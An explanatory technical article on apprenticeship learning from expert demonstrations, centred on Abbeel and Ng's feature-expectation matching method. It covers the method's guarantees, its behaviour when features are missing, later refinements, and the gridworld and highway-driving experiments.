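# Apprenticeship Learning from Expert Demonstrations, for One Agent and for Several

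## What is apprenticeship learning, and what does the learner start with?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it, without being given a formula for measuring performance. The expert may be a person or another program. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form, with highway driving as the main example.

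A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. These aims often conflict, as when keeping up speed means changing lanes to overtake a slow lorry. Abbeel and Ng considered themselves competent drivers but did not believe they could write down how much weight each aim should get. The goal is easy to state in English, but a computer needs it as a function of where the cars are. In their experience, and that of engineers they had talked to, people adjust this function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot optimising a badly written function can exploit it in ways its designer never wanted. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than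 writing such a function, and it is how people teach teenagers.

### Driving as a decision process

The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Abbeel and Ng built a small highway simulator whose parts illustrate the terms of an MDP.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. On the highway, it includes the car's lane and the positions of the other cars. An *action* is a choice available to the driver. The simulator has five actions. Three steer the car into the left, middle or right lane, and two take it off the road to drive along the left or right side. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state, and the *initial-state distribution* gives the chance of starting in each state. A *policy*,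 written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A driver's habits would be a policy if they were spelled out for every possible situation. A *trajectory* is a record of the states visited in one run, and usually the actions taken. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so two minutes of driving make a trajectory of 1,200 steps.

The *reward function* R attaches a number to each state, here between −1 and 1, and says how good it is to be there. The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps away (ten seconds, in this simulator) weighs about 37 per cent as much as a crash now. Adding up the discounted rewards and averaging over chance gives the *value* of a policy:

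value of π = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π ]

The simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road, so at times the driver can avoid a collision only by leaving the road. The best policy in that situation depends entirely on the reward function R. If R penalises collisions more than driving on the verge, the best policy is to swerve off the road; otherwise it is to drive into the car ahead.

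Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with finding a high-value policy when the reward is available. In apprenticeship learning the reward is missing, but the learner still has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the initial-state distribution. Abbeel and Ng call this reward-free model an MDP\R. In it, the traffic behaves as before and the learner can try any policy, but it needs the demonstrations to tell a good drive from a bad one.

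### Actions, rewards or performance

The most obvious thing to learn from two minutes of somebody's driving is which action they took in each state. *Behavioural cloning* treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the designer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model such as a neural network, chooses a measure of how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the model to make that distance small. In this basic form, the learner does not need to drive during training.

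*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and works out how to behave. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers the reward might learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference it can apply anywhere in the city.

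*Apprenticeship learning*, in the narrow sense used from here on, means finding a policy whose value under the expert's true reward is at most a small amount ε below the expert's. The learner never finds out what that reward is. Suppose the expert passes a lorry on the left, the learner passes it on the right, and the true reward is the same in either lane. This is a mistake under behavioural cloning but not under apprenticeship learning, because the value is the same. The learner's best guess at the reward can also be wrong, as long as its driving scores as well as the expert's on the true one.

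Researchers use the term "apprenticeship learning" in different ways. Abbeel and Ng apply it to all learning from an expert, and list "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, prefer "imitation learning" for the whole field. They divide it into cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, and put Abbeel and Ng's kind of method in the second group. That is a reasonable way to sort algorithms, because the 2004 method does search for rewards along the way. But it blurs the difference in what the methods are meant to achieve, so the narrow sense of "apprenticeship learning" is worth keeping.

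### From copying to matching

The earliest approach was to copy actions. At the end of the 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a camera image and laser range readings as input and produced a direction of travel. The van drove a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. The first version learned from 1,200 artificial road pictures, without a human expert. Each picture was paired with the steering that would bring the van back to the centre of the road.

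Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* introduced a human driver. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network learned to reproduce the steering from the camera image. Afterwards the network could drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not seen in training. But Pomerleau saw a problem that behavioural cloning still has. A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows how to return there after drifting, but a network that makes small errors will drift. His solution was to shift each camera image sideways in software, in seven steps of 25 centimetres to either side, and to correct the steering to match. This worked, but fourteen out of every fifteen training examples now showed a position the driver had never been in, with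 steering based as much on geometry as on the demonstration. Road-following has a simple rule for what the expert would have done from a slightly different position, but many other tasks do not.

For a second early system, described in *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people's control actions in a flight simulator and had a program turn the logs into an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001) give the details in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people flew the same plan 30 times each, from take-off to landing, and produced about 90,000 recorded control events. For each pilot, the program built decision trees, which are nested if–then rules, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. The autopilots flew very smoothly because the program pruned away the pilots' slips and the corrections that followed them.

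The clones were also brittle. One take-off rule was roughly to pull back hard on the stick if the nose was still low and the aircraft was moving. The pilot did this to climb to 2,000 feet, but the rule does not include that goal. Bain and Sammut connect this absence of goals with the fact that the clones could fail completely in situations outside the training data. Their explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the simpler one that the data did not cover enough situations.

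In an early alternative from 1997, Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal had a robot arm follow a demonstrated movement, using a reward that penalised any departure from the recorded path. This suits an arm repeating one motion, but Abbeel and Ng point out that it would not work on a highway, where the traffic is different every time.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of finding the reward an agent is maximising, given measurements of what it does and senses and a model of its surroundings. Control theorists had already studied a related problem, inverse optimal control, which Osa and colleagues trace to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms. Two require the expert's entire policy, and the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell intended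 them for teaching skills to machines and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so any algorithm needs a further rule to choose among them.

That ambiguity is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know what an animal is after, but it may not be for an engineer who wants a car driven well. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng introduced a method that still searches for a reward, on the ground that reinforcement learning as a field presupposes the reward to be the most compact and transferable description of a task, but does not have to find the correct one. Their guarantee concerns the policy, and it rests on matching the expert's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each thing the designer has chosen to measure. Ng and Russell had defined their problem for optimal behaviour, but Abbeel and Ng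 assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

### What the learner has to work with

The learner must be given the MDP\R, which in practice means known transition probabilities or a simulator. The demonstrations do not supply this. Abbeel and Ng note that in their experiments they do not rely on the expert's runs to learn how the world responds to actions. For a simulated highway, the simulator already provides the model. For a real car, somebody has to build the model first, and a guarantee about value in the model holds on the road only to the extent that the model is accurate.

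The designer must also choose the features. A feature is a measurement of the state on a scale from 0 to 1, and φ(s) stands for the list of all k of them in state s. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of these measurements,

R*(s) = w* · φ(s),

where the learner has φ but not the weights w*. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The highway simulator has fifteen features: five record which lane or verge the car is on, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

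This is the assumption I would expect to cause the most trouble outside a simulator.

Abbeel and Ng list not changing lanes too often among the things drivers care about, but none of the fifteen features measures it. A learner that matches all fifteen could still change lanes far more often than the expert did. Richer features help, and with a separate feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. But the learner must then estimate many more quantities from the same demonstrations.

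The learner also starts with a solver, a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes any weights w and returns the best policy for the reward w · φ. Abbeel and Ng take the solver as given and, to keep the exposition simple, assume that the policies it returns are exactly optimal. For the highway problem, they solved a simplified version with a finite grid of states. The method calls the solver again for each new candidate reward, so it will fail on any task that reinforcement learning can't solve even when the reward is available.

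The learner needs only a record of the states the expert visited, because the features depend on states alone. Behavioural cloning also needs the expert's actions. In the highway experiment, the demonstration of each driving style was a single two-minute trajectory. The learner never receives a reward signal and cannot ask the driver questions. Its only evidence of what the driver wanted is how the 1,200 recorded states score on the fifteen features.

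## Why does matching the expert's feature expectations match the expert's performance?

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Two policies that collect the same amount of every feature therefore collect the same reward, whatever the weights are.

### From feature totals to value

The *feature expectations* of a policy π are its expected discounted totals of all the features:

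μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

The expert's feature expectations are a list of k numbers, one per feature. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name "somewhat misleading" because it doesn't mention that the feature values are discounted and summed over time.

Suppose a delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and two features. *Progress* is its speed along the route as a fraction of the maximum, and *time near pedestrians* is 1 at any step when somebody is close by and 0 otherwise. A robot that drives at full speed at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units of progress, the most possible. The expert is a human operator with feature expectations (7, 1).

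The weights in the reward w · φ(s) stay the same throughout a run, so they come outside the sum:

value of π = E[ w · φ(s₀) + γ w · φ(s₁) + … | π ] = w · μ(π)

If the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), the operator's value is 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 3. Any other policy with feature expectations (7, 1) also has a value of 3, and the two policies' values would still be equal if the weights were different.

Usually the learner only gets close. Write d for the difference μ(π) − μ(expert), so that the difference in value is w · d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of such a product to the length of one list times the length of the other, where the length ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So if ‖d‖ is at most ε and ‖w‖ is at most 1,

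|value of π − value of expert| = |w · d| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The condition on w holds because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and a vector's Euclidean length is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

For example, a robot with feature expectations (7, 0.5) is at distance 0.5 from the operator. With weights (0.5, −0.5), its value is 3.25, which differs from the operator's by 0.25. With weights (0, −1), when only pedestrians matter, the gap is 0.5, and no permitted weights make it larger. Because ε is measured in total reward over a whole run, its size should be judged against the maximum of 10.

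The learner doesn't need to find w to match the expert's performance, and matching feature expectations would not determine w. Many different weights can lead to policies with the same feature expectations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee also works in both directions, so a policy that matches a poor expert will perform about as poorly.

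### Mixing policies with one coin toss

The learner may not have any single policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. Suppose the robot has three policies to choose from. A drives at full speed through a busy square, B drives slowly along empty back streets, and C takes a ring road. The last row of the table shows a mixture of the three.

| Policy | Progress | Time near pedestrians | Value with w = (0.5, −0.5) | Value with w = (0, −1) |
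|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Expert | 7 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Mixture | 7 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A does exactly as well as the expert under the first set of weights but much worse under the second, and the learner does not know which set is true.

To mix two policies, the robot tosses a biased coin before the run starts and follows the chosen policy to the end. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its expected totals are the weighted average, λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). The same works for three policies with a random draw. Drawing A, B and C with probabilities 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11 gives

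progress: (2 × 10 + 6 × 5 + 3 × 9) / 11 = 77/11 = 7

time near pedestrians: (2 × 4 + 6 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 11 = 11/11 = 1.

This is an exact match, so the mixture has the expert's value under all weights. (With weights (0.5, −0.5) the robot would do better to use C every time, but a learner that only matches has no reason to.)

No two of the three policies would be enough here. Abbeel and Ng use Carathéodory's theorem from geometry to show that k + 1 policies are always enough for k features, so the fifteen highway features need at most sixteen. The learner only needs to mix *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) describes the feature expectations that mixing can reach as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, spanned by those of the deterministic policies. The expert's true feature expectations lie inside this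 polytope, so an exact match exists. An estimate from a few recorded runs can fall outside, and then the learner can only get close to the estimate.

The robot should toss the coin only once, at the start. For example, suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor with a charger at each end, and its two policies are to always go left and to always go right. If it picks one policy at the start, it reaches a charger, but if it tosses the coin again at every step, it wanders back and forth.

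A mixture can still be converted into a single policy that depends only on the current state. In each state, the new policy takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does there, with each visit weighted by its discount. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that this policy has the same value as the mixture. In the corridor, it is random only in the middle. Only the left-going policy ever reaches the states to the left of the middle, so the robot keeps going left there.

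### Equal averages, different runs

The mixture of A, B and C matches the operator on average, but most of its runs may be very different from the operator's. In 2/11 of runs (about 18 per cent), the robot uses A and spends on average four times as long near pedestrians as the operator. In 6/11 of runs, it avoids pedestrians completely.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this is harmless, because value is also an average over runs. It is a problem if the robot's owner also wants a limit on each run, such as at most two units of time near pedestrians. A weighted sum of features cannot express that limit unless the state includes a running count of that time.

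More detailed features may not help. Suppose that at every step a robot chooses between two equally fast streets, one crowded and one empty. Robot X tosses a fair coin once and sticks to the result, so its total time near pedestrians is either 10 or 0. Robot Y tosses the coin at every step, so its total varies less, with a standard deviation of about 1.15. Both totals average 5. The robots also have the same occupancy measure, which is the discounted count of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Syed and colleagues observe that with a separate feature for every state–action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. So a learner that matches feature expectations cannot distinguish X from Y, even with features this detailed.

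Osa and colleagues' survey describes one alternative, which is to match the whole distribution of feature totals across runs, including their spread. X and Y would then look very different. The survey cites cloning and inverse reinforcement learning methods that do this, but explains that averages are popular because they are less noisy than individual runs.

### Estimating the expert's totals

The argument so far takes μ(expert) as known. In practice, the learner estimates it by averaging the discounted feature totals of m recorded runs. Stopping each recording after a finite time costs little: with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to any feature's total. Chance differences between runs are the larger problem. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner comes within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ if

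m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

Half of ε covers the error in the estimate, and the other half covers the learner's failure to match the estimate exactly.

By this formula, about 1,750 runs are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the delivery robot will come within 1 (a tenth of the maximum) of the operator's value. With fifteen features, a discount factor of 0.99 and the same relative accuracy, the number rises to about 19,000. The formula's number is always sufficient, and far fewer runs may be enough in a particular case, but the theorem does not guarantee the performance of a policy learned from a single run, as was done in the highway experiment.

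The number of demonstrations needed also grows with k, so a designer who adds features to be safe must collect more demonstrations. Syed and Schapire later proved a bound for their own algorithm in which k appears only inside the logarithm, and they believed the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

### When the features miss something

Now suppose the true reward has a part that the features do not capture:

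R*(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s), with e(s) never larger than ε_R in size.

Over a whole run, the missed part can add or subtract at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). In the worst case the expert gains that much and the learner loses it, so the learner's value is below the expert's by at most

ε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

Syed and Schapire include this second term explicitly in their analysis. Abbeel and Ng state only that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest missed amount, and call this "graceful degradation". The multiplier is 20 when the discount factor is 0.9, and 200 when it is 0.99.

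The guarantee degrades gracefully only if the amount of reward the features miss is small in every state. If the designer of the delivery robot forgets to measure pedestrians and the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), then ε_R is 0.5 and the second term is 10. But under those weights, the values of the best and worst imaginable policies differ by only 10, so the guarantee no longer rules out any policy.

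*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example in which the worst case occurs. Five cells in a row have rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The expert moves to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner has a single feature, which indicates only whether the agent is in the middle cell. A policy that moves left and alternates between the first two cells passes through the middle just as often as the expert does. With a discount factor of 0.9, both policies have a feature expectation of 0.54, but the expert's value is about 6.2 and the other policy's is about −6.2. That is the lowest value any policy can have in this world, and more demonstrations would not help the learner avoid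 it.

A worse demonstration would be safer for the learner. If the expert goes to the middle and then moves back and forth between the third and fourth cells, its value falls to about 2.1. The only other deterministic policy that matches it is its mirror image, with a value of about −2.1, so the learner can't fall as far below the expert.

Haug and colleagues scale w* to length 1 and measure the danger by the *teaching risk*, which is the length of the part of w* that the learner's features cannot capture. A learner that matches the expert's expectations exactly on its own features performs worse than the expert by at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' full feature expectations. In the five-cell world, the only cell the learner can recognise has a reward of zero, so the risk is 1, the maximum.

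They also tested how often a high risk leads to poor performance, using 20-by-20 grids with random rewards and learners with random, incomplete sets of features. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high. So a missing feature makes a disaster possible but not likely, at least when the omission is unrelated to the reward. This result may not apply when a designer leaves out pedestrians because they are hard to detect, since that omission is not random.

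Features can also fail when what matters is how they combine. Suppose the operator stops whenever pedestrians are near and makes all 7 units of progress while the street is clear. A robot that drives at full speed past every pedestrian and slowly elsewhere can have the same totals, 7 and 1. Both features are measured correctly, but no weighted sum of them can capture whether the robot is moving *while* near somebody, which is what matters here.

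### Finding the missing features

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng named automatic feature construction as an important open problem. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm, FIRL, that builds features of this "and" type. FIRL starts from a large collection of simple component features and joins the ones that seem relevant to the expert's behaviour into logical combinations. It returns a reward function and the new features, and both can be used on a different road.

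Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with earlier methods on a simulated highway. For a law-abiding driving style, FIRL's policy was 0.025 away from the expert's feature expectations and drove at an average speed of 2.31, against the expert's 2.41. The policy from Abbeel and Ng's method was 0.202 away and drove at 1.05, hardly better than random driving (0.220 and 1.05). Levine and colleagues attribute the poor results of a related method to irrelevant features that it cannot discard, and the same explanation probably applies to Abbeel and Ng's method. This result is consistent with the 2004 guarantee, which requires more demonstrations as the number of features grows and does not cover roads the learner has not trained on. But it does show that choosing features well works better than giving the learner every feature one can think of.

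Later methods make the reward more flexible in other ways. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learn a nonlinear function of the features and estimate how relevant each one is. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, again build logical combinations of features, but use a statistical method to do so. All of these methods start from measurements that somebody has supplied. They can discover that speed near a police car matters, for example, but only if the data include the locations of police cars.

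A person can supply the missing features. Haug and colleagues have a teacher add one feature at a time, such as a new sensor, always picking the one that reduces the teaching risk most. This worked clearly better than adding features at random, but the teacher needs the true weights to calculate the risk, and people usually cannot write those down. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that requires less from the person. It works out which features the demonstrator paid too little attention to and requests more demonstrations that concentrate on them. The designer still has to provide the list of candidate features.

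It may be possible to estimate how much information is missing even if nobody knows what it is. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may make B appear better and the doctors appear wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal, and look for the smallest adjustment to the reward in each patient's case that would make the recorded decisions look right.

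In a cancer treatment simulator, hiding progressively more of the patient's state from the learner reduced ordinary inverse reinforcement learning's accuracy in predicting the expert's decisions from 93.7 to 87.9 per cent and roughly tripled the necessary adjustment, from 0.54 to 1.65. On real intensive-care records, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted only 63 per cent of clinicians' decisions even with every recorded variable, and the adjustment was larger than in the simulator. Some of that adjustment may reflect information the clinicians had at the bedside that nobody recorded. But the method also counts clinicians' mistakes as missing information, so a large adjustment is a reason to look for an unrecorded feature but doesn't prove that one exists.

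## How does Abbeel and Ng's algorithm find such a policy, and how well did it work?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a short list of useful policies, calling the reinforcement learning solver once for each. A learner could in principle compute the feature expectations of every deterministic policy and look for a mixture that matches the expert's, but even small worlds have too many policies for this. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves has 4^100, or about 10^60.

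1. Estimate μ(expert) from the recorded runs. Choose any starting policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the solver to find the best policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, or estimate them by running it in the simulator. Add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

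In symbols, step 2 computes

t = max over w of [ min over j of w · (μ(expert) − μ(π_j)) ].

This is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It produces a reward under which the expert does better than every policy the learner has found so far. This reward does not have to be the true one. It identifies a kind of reward under which the current policies do badly, and step 4 adds a policy that does well under it. Once the margin falls to ε, no permitted weights make the expert better than every policy on the list by more than ε. The true weights are among the permitted ones, so at least one policy on the list is within ε of the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm does not identify which.

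Abbeel and Ng give two ways to get a final policy. The designer can test the listed policies and pick one that drives acceptably, which means looking at no more than k + 1 of them. The designer's judgement then supplies information about the reward that the demonstrations did not. The other way is to compute the mixture of listed policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. This mixture is within ε of the expert, so the guarantee applies to it and nobody has to pick a policy.

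### Two ways to find the weights

The *max-margin* version solves step 2 exactly. It maximises t subject to

w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(π_j) + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

The limit on the length of w involves squares, which makes this a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with good existing solvers. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations and the other contains those of the listed policies. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between them, and the margin t equals the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of listed policies.

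The *projection* version needs only arithmetic. It tracks a single running mixture, with feature expectations m, and uses μ(expert) − m as the weights. After the solver returns a new policy, the algorithm moves m to the point closest to μ(expert) on the line from m to the new policy's feature expectations.

We can test the algorithm on the delivery robot from the previous section. The operator's feature expectations for progress and time near pedestrians are (7, 1), and those of the robot's three policies are A = (10, 4), B = (5, 0) and C = (9, 1). Suppose the learner starts with B.

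| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Policy added | Running mixture | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | B | (5, 0) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 24, 10, 19 | A | (6.71, 1.37) | 0.47 |
| 2 | (0.29, −0.37) | 1.46, 1.46, 2.27 | C | (7.05, 1.31) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (−0.05, −0.31) | −1.74, −0.25, −0.76 | B | (6.87, 1.20) | 0.24 |

The first weights are (7, 1) − (5, 0) = (2, 1). They reward the robot for spending time near pedestrians, because B spends none and the operator spends a little. Under these weights the solver picks A, the policy that goes straight through the crowd. The best point on the line between B and A uses A in 34 per cent of runs. That mixture has slightly too little progress and too much time near pedestrians, so the second weights reward progress and penalise time near pedestrians. Under these weights the solver picks C.

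With ε = 0.5, the algorithm would have stopped after round 1. If the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), the mixture of A and B has a value of 2.67, compared with 3 for the operator.

The max-margin version also finds A and then C. The operator then lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm can output the exact match (2/11 A, 6/11 B, 3/11 C). The projection version has the same three policies but stores only one mixture of them. After round 2, that mixture uses A in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent in the exact match. The algorithm can lower A's share only by mixing in more of the other policies, so it goes back and forth between B and C and takes six more rounds to get within 0.1 of the operator.

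*Away steps*, which move directly away from a bad policy in the mixture, address this weakness. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a general optimisation method in 1956, and Wolfe later added these steps to it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* identifies the projection version, up to a small modification, as an instance of that method. In the robot's third round, one step away from A would bring the distance down to 0.20 instead of 0.24.

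### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a number of rounds that is at most proportional to

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ).

The proof is mostly geometry. Let d be the distance from the running mixture to the expert. The solver returns the policy that goes furthest in the direction of the expert. Since some mixture of policies matches the expert exactly, at least one policy goes as far in that direction as the expert does, and the new policy is therefore at least level with the expert. In the worst case it is exactly level but a long way off to one side. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so it can be at most √k/(1 − γ) to the side. The line from the mixture to the new policy then passes the expert at a distance of no more than

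d × √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²d²).

Each round therefore shrinks the distance by at least a fixed percentage while d is above ε. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that minimum is only 0.06 per cent, and the argument allows for up to about 5,350 rounds if the learner starts as far from the expert as possible, though the delivery robot needed only one round.

In this bound, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of rounds. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* proves that with away steps the number grows only with log(1/ε), so each halving adds the same number of rounds. This version also did better than the original in that paper's experiments.

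The second theorem is the bound on demonstrations from the previous section, m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ). The proof starts with one feature, whose total in any run, multiplied by 1 − γ, is between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, the average of m independent runs misses the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). With k features, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Abbeel and Ng then choose τ small enough that the vector of errors has length at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for the loop.

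For k = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for an operator whose totals jump between 0 and 10 from one run to the next. Real operators are more consistent. If each total had a standard deviation of 1, a normal approximation would give about 160 demonstrations for the same accuracy.

### The gridworld experiments

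Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent can try to move in any of four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it goes in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature per region to indicate whether the agent is in it. About nine regions in ten have no reward, and the others have random positive rewards. The expert follows the best policy for these rewards, but the learner never sees the rewards.

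When the learner was given the expert's exact feature expectations, both versions approached them at similar speeds over 30 rounds. The projection version was slightly faster on average, although it discards information that the max-margin version keeps.

The next question was how many demonstrations the learner needs. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simple methods of copying actions:

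- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell the expert has visited and moves at random elsewhere.
- A second method uses the same action probabilities throughout each region, taken from how often the expert chose each action there.
- A third always takes the expert's most common action in the region.

Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two region-based methods never came that close, because one rule for each region of 256 cells is too crude to describe the expert's behavior. Mimicking could eventually do as well, but only after seeing the expert act in most of the 16,384 cells. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it in advance which regions had rewards. By comparison, guaranteeing a value within 5 points of the expert's, on a scale with a maximum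 of 100, would take about 400,000 demonstrations under the theorem.

The set-up suited the algorithm, however. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features the algorithm was given, and the algorithm could plan with an exact model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its list, which can only be identified with the true reward. Without that reward, a learner would have to use the mixture or ask a person to choose. The experiment is good evidence that 64 weights are easier to learn than the right action in each of 16,384 cells. It is weaker evidence of how the algorithm compares with a copying method that can generalise sensibly from one cell to the next.

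### Five ways to drive

The highway simulator was a harder test because nobody had written down a true reward. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible:

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting anyone.
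- *Right lane nasty*: drive off the road on the right, and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle and drive through whatever is there.

The bad styles are useful because a program with built-in assumptions about good driving could not reproduce them. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style, then chose a policy by inspection.

The table gives the feature expectations for collisions and four of the five road positions. The position figures for each driver add up to about 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time. (The fifth position, off the road to the left, was almost always zero.)

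| Style | Driver | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| | Learner | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| | Learner | 0.1332 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Right lane nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| | Learner | 0.0000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
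| Right lane nasty | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| | Learner | 0.0569 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Learner | 0.0542 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the matches are close. The worst is the nasty driver, whose imitator spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane instead of 47. It also hit slightly more cars than the expert did. If hitting cars was all the expert cared about, the learner did the job better, but if the expert also liked the middle lane for its own sake, the learner gave up almost a third of that. Two minutes of driving cannot settle which it was. (The method makes no promise about the weights it finds, though Abbeel and Ng thought that the ones behind these policies generally made sense.)

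The policy that matched the nice driver had a collision figure of 0.0001. As a share of driving time, that is about a tenth of a second in contact with another car every 17 minutes. Under the guarantee, this error is negligible because the size of every weight is limited, including the one on collisions.

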